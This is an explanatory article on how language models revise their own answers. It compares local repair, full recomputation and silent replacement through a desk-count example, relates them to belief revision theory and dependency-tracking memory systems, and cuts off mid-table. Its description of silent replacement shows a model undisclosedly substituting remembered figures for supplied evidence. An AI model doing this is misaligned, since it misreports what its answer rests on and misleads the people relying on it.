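# Bounded self-correction in AI systems: local repair, full recomputation and silent changes of evidence

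## Three ways to revise an answer

In artificial intelligence, self-correction means that a system reviews an answer it has already given and changes it. These systems are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. A model answers a question by continuing the text of the question. When someone asks the model to check its answer, it continues a longer passage containing the question, the first answer and the request to check.

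Having a model review its own answer takes some computing but no human labour, which explains much of its appeal. But "the model revised its answer" can describe three different events. In local repair, the model fixes the part that was wrong and leaves the rest alone. In full recomputation, it works out the whole answer again from the same material. In silent replacement, it reaches a new answer by starting from different facts without mentioning the change. Someone who sees only the old and new answers often cannot tell which happened.

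This division is a way of organizing the subject, and researchers have no settled vocabulary for it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that even "self-correction" means different things in different papers. The closest published usage is in Chu's *When Evidence Changes* (2026), a study of models that keep notes on hospital records. When a hospital document changes, Chu's "local repair" recomputes only the notes that the change invalidates, and "rebuild" recomputes every note. In that study, revision starts with a changed document, whereas most work on self-correction starts with a mistake by the model.

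### What an answer rests on

An answer's information basis is everything the answer is supposed to rest on: the question, the supplied documents, the results of the model's tool calls, and any stated assumptions. A model also has parametric knowledge, which it retains from training. This includes general skills such as arithmetic, which nobody would want to exclude, and particular facts, which may be out of date or conflict with the documents. If the task is to answer from a given report, a figure on the same matter that the model retained from training is outside the information basis.

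The derivation is the series of steps from the information basis to the answer. Models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is usually the only derivation that anyone can examine, but *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step methods, warns that it can show parts of the process without being a faithful record of it.

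Because a model conditions each step on what it has already written, an early mistake can carry through to the end. Cai and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which later steps stay coherent with one another and reinforce the first error. A step's dependents are the later steps and conclusions that rest on it, not everything that comes after it. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) repair agents (models that act over many steps with tools and stored notes) after a faulty note has misled them. They trace the damage through a graph that links each item to whatever it drew on, and they do not treat order alone as a link. They keep a step that drew on the faulty note if an unaffected source independently supports it.

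Wang and colleagues read these links from a log that the agent keeps as it runs. A plain chain of thought has no such log, so the links have to be worked out. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models do this for solutions to mathematical problems. They define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. The same links can be followed forwards from a step to its dependents. Even openly available models found 90% of the premises. The missed premises matter for repair, because a system that has no record of a dependent step will leave it wrong.

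### One slip and four responses

Suppose a company gives a model a report and asks how many desks it will need next year and how much rent it will pay. According to the report, the company has 240 staff, expects 15% of them to leave, plans to hire 30 people and wants 0.8 desks per person, with the total rounded up. The rent is 5,000 a month for 12 months and doesn't depend on the staffing figures.

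The correct derivation has 36 people leaving, 204 staying and 234 on the staff after hiring. Multiplying 234 by 0.8 gives 187.2, so the company needs 188 desks. If the model instead writes 34 for the number of people leaving, it gets 206, then 236, then 188.8, and answers 189. Only the 34 is a mistake in reasoning, since the later steps follow correctly from it (240 minus 34 is 206). Mukherjee and colleagues call a mistake like the 34 a native error, and they call valid steps built on a wrong premise, such as the 206, the 236 and the 189, accumulation errors. The rent doesn't depend on the 34, so it is correct even if the model worked it out last.

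The model could respond to the slip in at least four ways.

| Line | First answer | Local repair or full recomputation | Last line only | Remembered headcount of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers | 34 | 36 | 34 | 38 |
| Staff remaining | 206 | 204 | 206 | 212 |
| Staff after hiring | 236 | 234 | 236 | 242 |
| Desks | 189 | 188 | 188 | 194 |
| Rent | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Local repair changes an identified faulty part and its dependents and keeps everything else. In the example, the model corrects the 34, carries the correction through three more lines and leaves the rent unchanged. This requires localisation, which means finding the first faulty step, here the 34. A model that stopped its search at the 206 would find a correct subtraction and miss the earlier error.

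Full recomputation derives the answer again from the same information basis and keeps none of the earlier steps. It produces the same column of figures. It also needs less to start, since a suspicion that something is wrong is enough. But the model has to work out the rent again and may make a new mistake. Self-consistency, a related method, samples several independent answers and takes the most common one.

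Changing only the last line, from 189 to 188, corrects the answer, but the derivation no longer leads to it. The staff count in the text is still 236, so anyone who uses it to order laptops will buy two too many. Wang and colleagues object to the same shortcut in agents because the faulty item and anything derived from it remain available and can mislead later turns.

In the last column, the model has used a headcount of 250 retained from training instead of relying on the report, and has not said so. This is silent replacement, a revision that rests on different evidence or assumptions without disclosing them. Every step follows correctly from 250 staff (with 37.5 leavers rounded to 38), so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the change. The odd result of 194 might raise suspicion, but only by luck. If the model had remembered 241, it would have calculated 36 leavers, 205 staying, 235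 after hiring and exactly 188 desks, which is the right answer even though nobody supplied the headcount of 241.

### Where the feedback comes from

Huang and colleagues sort the feedback that prompts a revision by its source. Internal feedback comes from the model's own reassessment of its output, while external feedback comes from people, other models, tools or reference material. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no outside information about whether the answer was right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses the standard arrangement, in which one model generates, criticises and revises the answer. For the desks, that would mean asking the model to check its work without giving it any new information.

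A calculator that returns 36 for 15% of 240 is external feedback, and its output joins the information basis. In oracle feedback, someone who has the correct answer tells the model whether its attempt was right. Huang and colleagues remark that anyone who already has the right answer has little reason to ask the model. A model told that 189 is wrong no longer has to judge its answer for itself, though it still has to find the mistaken 34. Improvement under any external feedback is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

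Two rates describe what a round of revision does to a set of answers. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision makes right. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. A procedure with a high c can still do more harm than good if most of the answers were right to begin with. Whether intrinsic self-correction does more good than harm on reasoning tasks is a contested empirical question.

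### Bounded revision

A revision is bounded if whoever runs the system decides in advance what may change, what evidence the model may use, how many rounds it gets, and when it must stop.

By default, models often change more than they need to. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short working programs, so that they knew the smallest possible fix. For one bug that needed a single changed line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same tests as the one-line fix. Asking models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" raised the share of programs that passed by 2.3 percentage points. It also lowered the average excess edit, a normalised measure of change beyond the smallest fix, from 0.195 to 0.131, which still left plenty of unnecessary rewriting.

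The same tendency appears in prose, where restricting edits has a worse trade-off. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), models told to edit only the phrase or sentence a human editor had changed often made wider changes anyway. Holding them closer to the human scope made results worse on the lowest-scoring abstracts. A tight limit on edits probably suits planted bugs much better than weak abstracts, because a planted bug is local by construction and a weak abstract may have no single faulty phrase.

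Chu's hospital tasks illustrate a limit on evidence. A medication list may draw only on pharmacy documents, and a drug that appears only in other records counts as an error even if it is real. In one run, Chu added an off-limits treatment record naming an extra drug to the files of 20 patients. One of the two small models listed that drug for 4 of the 20, whether it used local repair, rebuilt the list or re-read the documents. The other model listed it for at most one patient under each method. The prompt stated which sources were allowed, but none of these methods enforced the rule.

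Cost largely determines the number of rounds. Huang and colleagues allowed at most two. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) allowed eight, to leave room for repeated correction while limiting expense and the growth of the conversation. They caution that the text may not have settled after eight rounds. Their tasks include writing a passage of an exact length that retains certain words. After each draft, a checking program reports every remaining violation, and the process ends at the first draft that has none.

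That last rule is a stopping condition. Unlike a cap on rounds, which applies however badly the revision is going, it defines when an answer is finished, and it can let in evidence that the other limits were meant to keep out. When Huang and colleagues reproduced earlier experiments with oracle feedback, they used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The model therefore never revised a correct answer, so γ was zero by construction. Without that feedback, a model must decide for itself whether an answer needs revising.

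### Explicit revision

A revision is explicit if it states what changed, why, and on what evidence. In the desk example, it would be enough to state that 15% of 240 is 36, not 34, that the two staff totals and the number of desks change as a result, that the inputs come from the report, and that the rent does not change.

A revision can be bounded without being explicit, or explicit without being bounded. In the first case, an operator might confine the model to the staffing lines and the report, allow one round, and receive a page with the figures 36, 204, 234 and 188. The page doesn't mention an earlier version, so a colleague who has already ordered 189 desks gets no warning. In the second case, a model with no limits might state that it is using a remembered headcount of 250 instead of the report's 240, explain why, list every line it rewrote, and keep revising as long as it finds something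 to improve. The evidence changes as much as it would in a silent replacement, but the reader can reject the 250 because the model disclosed it.

Chains of thought also sometimes show unstated recovery, in which a model writes an error and then reaches the right answer without acknowledging or correcting the error in the text. For example, it may write 34 and then continue with 204, 234 and 188.

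The stated reason for a revision can also be a poor one. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used a model's criticism of its own responses to make them less harmful, compared revisions made with and without a written critique. The critique improved harmlessness scores for small models and made no noticeable difference for large ones. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised responses were generally less harmful than the originals. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but the flawed critiques limit that transparency, because a reader who took each one as the reason for the change would sometimes have been misled.

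### The Self-Refine loop

Much current practice goes back to Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, although *Constitutional AI* had paired critique with revision a few months earlier. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method as a sequence of outputs y⁽⁰⁾, y⁽¹⁾, up to y⁽ᵀ⁾. The model writes a first answer, y⁽⁰⁾, then writes feedback on it and uses that feedback to write y⁽¹⁾. The cycle repeats until it reaches a set number of rounds or the output stops improving. The same model performs every step, with a different prompt for each, and needs no additional training. *Reflect* (2026) adapts the method to make responses conform to a written list of principles, adding a scoring step between critique and revision.

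Self-Refine thus provides for two of the four limits, the number of rounds and the stopping condition, but does not limit what the model can change. The model rewrites the whole output, and the procedure itself does not require it to preserve passages that the feedback did not mention or to keep to the supplied evidence. If the feedback says that 15% of 240 is 36, the model might produce a local repair, a full recomputation or a new calculation from 250 staff, and any of these would count as one round of refinement.

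A designer can build the missing limit into the output format. *Solvita* (2026), a system for competitive programming, has the model emit only a search-and-replace block after its first draft, which leaves the rest of the code unchanged. With GPT-5.4 and at most eight iterations, this method solved 82.42% of problems on one benchmark, compared with 75.76% when the model regenerated the whole program each time. Both versions could stop once all the tests passed, an outside signal that intrinsic self-correction lacks.

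## What a correction should leave unchanged

A search-and-replace format stops a model from rewriting passages it has no reason to change, but someone still has to decide which passages those are. Logicians and computer scientists studied a general version of this question long before language models existed. Their subject, belief revision, is how someone should change their beliefs after learning something new. The dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

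### Logic does not choose which belief to drop

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, illustrate the problem with three sentences: John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and John and Pedro are compatriots. If compatriots are people born in the same country, Massaguassú must be in Portugal. If a reliable source then places it in Brazil, at least one of the three sentences must be dropped. Dropping any one would remove the contradiction, and logic gives no reason to prefer one over another.

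AGM describes the possible responses as operations on a belief set, K, which is a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, so it contains everything that follows from its members. If Cn(A) is the set of all consequences of A, then K = Cn(K). Only a perfect reasoner could believe everything in such a set, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out.

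Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing, so K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K÷p, removes p along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest. Revision, K\*p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

K\*p = (K÷¬p) + p

To accept that Massaguassú is in Brazil, one first gives up the belief that it isn't, which followed from the three old sentences, and then adds the new belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists nearly parallel basic postulates for the two operations.

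| Postulate | Contraction (giving up p) | Revision (accepting p) |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains all its own consequences: K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The same: K\*p = Cn(K\*p) |
| Success | p goes, unless it is a logical truth: if p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ Cn(K÷p) | p gets in: p ∈ K\*p |
| Inclusion | Nothing new comes in: K÷p ⊆ K | Nothing comes in beyond what K and p imply together: K\*p ⊆ K+p |
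| Vacuity | If K did not contain p, nothing changes: K÷p = K | If K did not contain ¬p, revision is just addition: K\*p = K+p |
| Extensionality | Equivalent sentences get the same treatment: if p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K÷p = K÷q | The same: K\*p = K\*q |
| Recovery (contraction), consistency (revision) | Putting p back restores everything: K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | The result is consistent if p is |

Some of this applies directly to machine answers. Under the Levi identity and the inclusion postulate for contraction, everything in the revised set follows from the surviving old beliefs and the new sentence. Together they rule out silent replacement, because a headcount of 250 that came from neither the report nor the correction could not enter the set.

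The AGM postulates do not determine which old beliefs survive. AGM's construction starts from the largest subsets of the old beliefs that do not imply the unwanted sentence. For the three sentences about John and Pedro, taken by themselves, these are the three possible pairs. A selection function picks the best subsets, and the result keeps only the sentences common to all those it picks. Choosing one pair removes one sentence. Choosing the two pairs that include John's birthplace leaves only that sentence, and choosing all three leaves nothing. On a full belief set, all of these ways of choosing satisfy the postulates for contraction.

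Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to give up, so a system needs a separate way to rank them. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, roughly how useful they are in inquiry, so that a law of nature would normally be kept over a single observation. Almeida and Casals note that AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, gives little guidance on how to get such rankings from users or data. They add that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

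### The argument for changing little

The usual justification for AGM is economy, the principle that nobody should give up a belief unnecessarily. Applied to a machine's answer, the argument would be that a correction should change as little as possible, because most of the old answer is sound, every change risks a new mistake, and other people may already have relied on the parts that were right.

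The first premise is weaker than it seems. In the desk example, most of the reasoning was sound, but one wrong multiplication made the figures in four of the five lines wrong. A rule that minimised the number of changed lines would favour correcting only the last line.

Faults can also share a source, and AGM's recovery postulate handles some of these cases badly. Recovery is meant to prevent unnecessary loss of beliefs, and it suits someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds it again. In one of the logician Sven Ove Hansson's counterexamples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, and the reader stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery would require the reader to believe in both the son and the daughter again.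 The reader must therefore have kept the belief "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" all along, although only the novel supported it.

The second counterexample has a worse outcome. Someone who believes George is a mass murderer stops believing he is a criminal, then learns he is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, recovery also restores the belief that he is a mass murderer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction for closed belief sets that does without recovery. One candidate, severe withdrawal, avoids recovery but links unrelated beliefs. For example, a scholar might believe that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, there is at least one of these beliefs that she could not give up without losing the other.

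There is better evidence for the second premise, that change is risky. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had a language model build a knowledge graph, a network of facts, links and summaries, from 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of which had since been retracted. Two builds from the same abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248. Most of the differences after a rebuild would therefore have had nothing to do with the retractions. These unrelated differences need not all be errors, and a program that always gave the same output for the same input would produce none of them, but somebody may have to check each one again.

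Leaving items unchanged is risky too. Choudhary also tried the usual clean-up, which deletes the facts taken directly from a retracted paper but keeps whatever the system built on them. This only reduced the share of search queries that returned an invalid item from 32.2% to 28.0%. Caution about change is a reason to keep an item only if it does not depend on the fault.

Keeping the old work does not always save effort. In automated planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, Nebel and Koehler showed in 1995 that, in the worst case, modifying an existing plan is no easier than planning from scratch, and that requiring the planner to preserve as much of the old plan as possible can make the problem harder. Reuse may still save effort when the new problem is close to the old one.

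The third premise, about reliance, also has a counterpart in planning. Fox and colleagues argued in 2006 that stability is valuable in itself, and measured it by counting the actions that appear in the original plan or the revised one but not both. In their experiments, repairing a plan gave more stable results than replanning and could also be faster. When several plans are correct, reliance is a good reason to prefer the one closest to the original, since people may have made bookings based on it. Reliance doesn't justify keeping a mistake, though, because a warning would help the people who relied on it more.

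Even if all three premises hold, "as little as possible" still needs a definite meaning. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* (2000), Rott argues that the AGM theories never delivered minimal change, though their proponents often claimed they did. He proves that if a new sentence contradicts a consistent belief set, no two ways of accepting it can be ranked by comparing which beliefs each one adds or removes.

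The Massaguassú example shows why. Suppose two revisions both accept that Massaguassú is in Brazil, and only the first keeps John's birthplace. The first adds "Massaguassú is in Brazil and John was born in Portugal", which the second does not. The second loses "if Massaguassú is in Brazil, John was born in Portugal", which the old set contained because it contained "Massaguassú is not in Brazil". Each revision makes a change that the other does not, so by this standard every candidate is minimal, even though the first looks closer to the old beliefs. Keeping only what all the candidates share does not solve the problem, because only the new sentence and its consequences would survive.

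Rott considers the reply that contractions, at least, can be ranked by what they remove. He answers that this advantage disappears once the new sentence is added, because a revision that keeps more old beliefs also acquires more new ones. He also shows that AGM does not always follow the other common reading of economy, which is to drop the least entrenched belief. Its standard constructions sometimes keep the less entrenched of two conflicting beliefs.

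His proof depends on logical closure, but a written answer is finite, so we can measure minimal change by counting the changed lines or words. The smallest edit can still be the wrong one, as it was with the desks. Local repair is a more useful standard, and it requires knowing what depends on what.

### Keeping the reasons

A belief set does not record which beliefs depend on which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their beliefs have the same logical consequences, so their belief sets are identical. But when both learn that the party will oppose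 the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to.

A belief base keeps this difference by containing only the beliefs that someone holds in their own right and treating everything else as derived. A derived belief disappears when it loses its support. Belief bases also handle the Cleopatra example correctly. If the base contains the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, giving up "she had a child" removes both, and adding "she had a child" back restores only that belief.

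Bases also handle mistakes in reasoning better than closed sets do. If the rules of logic include arithmetic, a closed set that contains "15% of 240 is 34" is inconsistent and therefore contains every sentence. Nothing in it would show that the repair should start with the 34. In a base, the incorrect multiplication is still a separate item that one can remove.

The encyclopedia rejects a pairing that philosophers have often made, of bases with foundationalism and belief sets with coherentism. Foundationalism holds that justified beliefs rest on basic ones, and coherentism holds that beliefs justify one another by fitting together. Closure adds sentences to a belief set such as "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", which someone believes only because they believe that Paris is the capital, and few coherentists would count that as mutual support. Foundationalism is more practical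 for correcting an answer, because it states when a conclusion must be withdrawn.

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 implemented that picture. It works alongside a reasoning program, which records a justification for each conclusion it draws, listing the premises and earlier conclusions it used. A conclusion is "in" if it has at least one justification whose members are all in, and "out" otherwise. When someone withdraws a premise, the system finds every justification that used it, marks as out any conclusion with no other justification whose members are all in, and repeats the process for the conclusions that relied on those. It must also prevent two conclusions from staying in only because each justifies the other.

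The first answer in the desk example would produce the record below. Such systems treat each recorded inference as correct, so the table adds the assumption that the model multiplied correctly. The last two columns show the effect of withdrawing either the hiring plan or that assumption.

| Line | Recorded justification | Hiring plan withdrawn | Multiplication withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers: 34 | 240 staff, 15% leaving, correct multiplication | in | out |
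| Staff remaining: 206 | 240 staff, leavers | in | out |
| Staff after hiring: 236 | staff remaining, 30 hires | out | out |
| Desks: 189 | staff after hiring, 0.8 desks each, rounded up | out | out |
| Rent: 60,000 | 5,000 a month, 12 months | in | in |

The last column marks exactly the lines that local repair would change. The system identifies the lines that have lost their support, but the reasoner has to supply new ones, including the correct figure of 36. The system won't detect the error on its own, so if the hiring plan changes before someone points out the error, the 34 stays in.

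A conclusion can have more than one justification. If the lease also gives an annual rent of 60,000, the conclusion about the rent still stands after the monthly figure is withdrawn. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026), a design for a company's shared knowledge store, adapts Doyle's method and likewise keeps a conclusion as long as every item in at least one of its justifications holds.

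Johan de Kleer's 1986 version attaches sets of assumptions to each conclusion, so that several contexts can coexist, whereas Doyle's system relabels dependents when support fails, according to *PACMI* (2026), a memory system for language-model agents. With correct arithmetic, the figure of 188 desks would carry a label listing the headcount of 240, the 15%, the 30 hires and the desk ratio. The same record could also hold a headcount of 250, which would support 194 desks, with the 250 in that figure's label. The case of 241 staff, which happens to give 188 too, would have a separate label. Silent replacement is possible in an ordinary chain of thought because the model doesn't have to write down such labels.

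Neither system removes the choice described at the start of this section. When a contradiction appears, the records show which assumptions produced it. In the Massaguassú case, those would be all three sentences, and someone would still have to decide which to drop.

### Records that language models write

The classical systems received their justifications from programs that could report exactly which rule they had applied. With a language model, designers have to extract a record of justifications from its text, prompt the model to produce one, or work without one.

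*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) maps what each claim in a conversation rests on and whether the claim still stands. A language model classifies each utterance under one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising, undermining or revising, and a conventional program updates the map. To check a proposed next statement, the program starts from the matching claim and follows the links back. It accepts the statement only if everything it reaches still stands. It follows the links forwards to find what a withdrawn premise affects.

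The program needs to follow the links all the way. In 64 test cases with known dependencies, it found the right set 13 times when it checked only direct dependents and all 64 times when it followed every link. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain of about 550 tokens (word fragments), and 61 right when given 51,000 tokens of surrounding material. The map's advantage in this test was therefore mostly speed and cost.

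The guarantee covers the recorded map, whose accuracy depends on how well the model reads the conversation. On a benchmark with clearly marked edits, the model recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 cases where an edit withdrew a relevant premise. On a more natural 13-turn conversation between engineers, the best of four models labelled a turn exactly right 63% of the time.

Choudhary instead requires the model to write a "receipt" whenever it adds an item to the graph. The receipt lists alternative sets of source statements, each supposedly enough to support the item. This is close to de Kleer's labels, except that the model reports its own reasons. Choudhary audited the receipts by removing evidence and asking the same model five times whether it would still reach the conclusion from what remained.

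Receipts for narrow claims that two names refer to the same thing agreed with the audit in 68% of cases after the real retractions and 85% after a different kind of deletion. Receipts for whole summaries agreed in only 33% and 36% of cases, and in every error a summary was kept that should have been removed. This was largely because the format counted a set of evidence that supported one sentence as support for the entire summary. When the model wrote a separate receipt for each sentence, agreement rose to 100% and 88%, although the sentences also became much shorter.

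With the original receipts, deleting every affected summary and trusting the rest left 0.4% of queries returning invalid items after the real retractions, compared with 28.0% for the usual clean-up. Choudhary acknowledges an important gap in the audit, which is that an item passes if the model can reproduce it from parametric knowledge, even when no surviving document supports it.

*Weaver* (Zheng, Mao and Shi, 2026) applies similar rules to a person's preferences, which it infers from old conversations. Memories that are convincing only together form a support group, and a conclusion stands as long as one complete group remains valid. When a premise changes, the model reassesses the affected groups in dependency order, settling each conclusion before judging anything built on it. A later date alone is not enough to overturn an earlier preference. The update removes conclusions that have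 lost support before adding new ones, as in the Levi identity.

Weaver reached 86.4% accuracy on one benchmark of personalised answers, against 70.4% for the best competing method. It is hard to credit much of this lead to premise revision, because removing the component that interprets and revises conclusions lowered the score by 2.2 points on that benchmark and 6.9 on another, and that component also has other functions. Zheng and colleagues say that their more detailed diagnostic tests do not separately measure how well Weaver handles changing preferences.

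Corrections to a mathematical proof need a finer distinction, because a lemma can remain true but stop being useful. In *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent works on a conjecture that may change. Its memory records which results support a claim, which premises those results depend on, and which checks must be redone after a revision. If a step in the argument fails, the agent can repair the argument and keep the claim. If a counterexample refutes the claim, the agent has to revise it and recheck the support for the new version. It can also split the claim into parts.

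In one example, the agent assumed that a certain curvature stayed below a fixed multiple of a constant. A counterexample refuted the assumption but not the conjecture. A weaker bound still held near the solution, so the memory kept it, along with a new obligation to show that the algorithm's path stayed in that region. In a test on published results, PACE completed 20 of 51 proofs. That figure is for the whole system and doesn't show how much the rechecking contributed.

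*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ERASE, a system that stores facts without recording the reasons for them. When a new document arrives, ERASE retrieves the stored facts most similar to it. A language model decides whether the document supports each fact, has no bearing on it or makes it false, and then tries to rewrite the false ones. The system stores dates with the facts to record when each was true. With two open models, ERASE was 6 to 13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary retrieval on news and on conversations that stated every change directly.

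ERASE did only about as well as the baselines when it had to infer a change. For example, if Bob says he has left his job, Jane is no longer his colleague, even if he never mentions her. A likely reason is that ERASE retrieves facts by similarity, and a fact about Jane's colleagues can depend on the news about Bob without resembling it.

Similarity can also suggest dependencies that do not exist. In *TRACE* (2026), a system for checking whether agents' memories are still valid, one model call proposes conflicts and another checks them against the original observations. A later conversation about trains does not cancel an itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can cancel a recommendation made for the old one. *PACMI* adds that invalidating a record should not mean deleting it, because the old value still correctly answers questions about the past.

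Dependency links can also spread mistakes. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), keeping track of unfinished checks let the model GLM complete the same repairs with fewer calls, but the extra opportunities sometimes led DeepSeek to spread an upstream error. In the paper's theoretical model, requiring earlier items to be validated first prevented that damage but could also hold back useful updates.

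### How well models revise beliefs

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early test of whether models revise beliefs sensibly without such records. It is based on how people suppress earlier inferences. In a standard example from psychology, the premises are that Anna will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has an essay to write. The natural conclusion is that she will study late. Adding "if the library is open, she will study late" casts doubt on that conclusion, because the library might be closed, but adding "if she has a textbook to read, she will study late" does not, because it only gives her another reason to go.

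Belief-R presents premises in sequence, and later premises may or may not require the model to abandon its earlier conclusion. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models with various prompts and found that they generally struggled to revise appropriately. Models that were good at updating often did worse when no update was necessary. A test containing only cases that require a change would have made those models look better than they were.

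These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. In a later test, ReviseQA, a model must judge the same conclusion again after each of seven edits to the facts. The score is the share of 930 scenarios in which the model gets every judgement right up to a given point. This is a severe standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of being right after each edit would be right all seven times in only 48% of scenarios.

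| Model | First two edits, alone | First two, with the map | All seven edits, alone | All seven, with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 54.4% | 0.8% | 20.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 61.2% | 4.5% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 62.8% | 16.1% | 34.8% |

The map improved every model, and in the first two edits it brought the weakest model above unaided GPT-4o. In these runs the program received the edits in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted them from the raw text instead, the scores changed by at most 2.3 points. All the models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so their unaided scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

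On long, open-ended conversations, the map helped mainly when the conversation had later revised a premise relevant to the question. In those cases, answers with the map scored 0.249 on average, against 0.202 with ordinary retrieval. When every premise still held, the scores were 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with ordinary retrieval, and He and colleagues found no significant difference for any of the five models.

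## Whether to revise at all

On Belief-R, models that were good at changing unsound conclusions were often worse at leaving sound ones alone. Having a model review its answers involves the same trade-off, because the review can correct wrong answers but also spoil right ones.

### Counting gains and losses

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises all its answers. Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right beforehand and p₁ the share that are right afterwards. The wrong answers make up 1 − p₀ of the total and revision corrects a share c of them, so it gains (1 − p₀)c. It corrupts a share γ of the right answers, so it loses p₀γ. The net change is

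p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this is exact arithmetic rather than a theory about models. It holds for any set of answers marked by the same rule before and after revision. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, had already separated a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to fix wrong ones.

Revision raises accuracy only if the gain exceeds the loss, which means

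c > γ × p₀/(1 − p₀)

The multiplier p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right first answers for every wrong one, and it rises steeply as the first answers become more accurate.

| Initial accuracy | Multiplier | c needed to break even if γ is 2% | Change in accuracy if c is 30% and γ is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% | +12.5 points |
| 75% | 3 | 6% | +3.75 points |
| 90% | 9 | 18% | −1.5 points |
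| 95% | 19 | 38% | −3.25 points |

The revising behaviour is the same in every row of the last column, but it helps when the first answers are mediocre and does harm when they are good. When 95% of first answers are correct, a corruption rate above 1/19 (about 5.3%) lowers accuracy whatever the correction rate, because correcting every wrong answer would add only five points. A review step that helped last year's model may therefore need to be removed when a better model replaces it.

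Reitich gives an example in which two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt.

| Worked solution in the prompt | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's, given to Llama 3.2 | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% | 67.4% | 39.5% | 27.2% |
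| Llama 3.2's, given to Mistral | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 5.8% |

The extra solution comes from a different model, so this isn't intrinsic self-correction, but gains and losses are counted the same way. A correction rate of nearly 40% doesn't by itself show that revision helped. In the first row, even a 100% correction rate would have left a net loss, because Llama 3.2 had only 81 wrong answers to correct and lost 114 right ones.

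The two rates depend on the procedure and the questions, so they may not hold for others. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. With material from Mistral added to the prompt, it broke 100. In another experiment, Mistral received Llama 3.2's solutions, and rates measured on two samples of problems predicted accuracy on a third with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. The average error rose to 7.1 points when the target problems all came from a single level of complexity, and measuring separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. Someone who measures c and γ on easy questions should measure them again before revising answers to hard ones.

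### The experiments of 2023

The best-known evidence against intrinsic self-correction comes from Huang and colleagues, who chose three tests on which earlier papers had reported large improvements. They used 1,319 school math word problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA that require combining several facts. The models had to answer the HotpotQA questions from parametric knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered every question, while the other models answered random samples of 200 from GSM8K and 200 from CommonSenseQA.

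After the model's first answer, each round used two prompts. The first told the model to "review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the second told it to improve the answer based on the problems it had found.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
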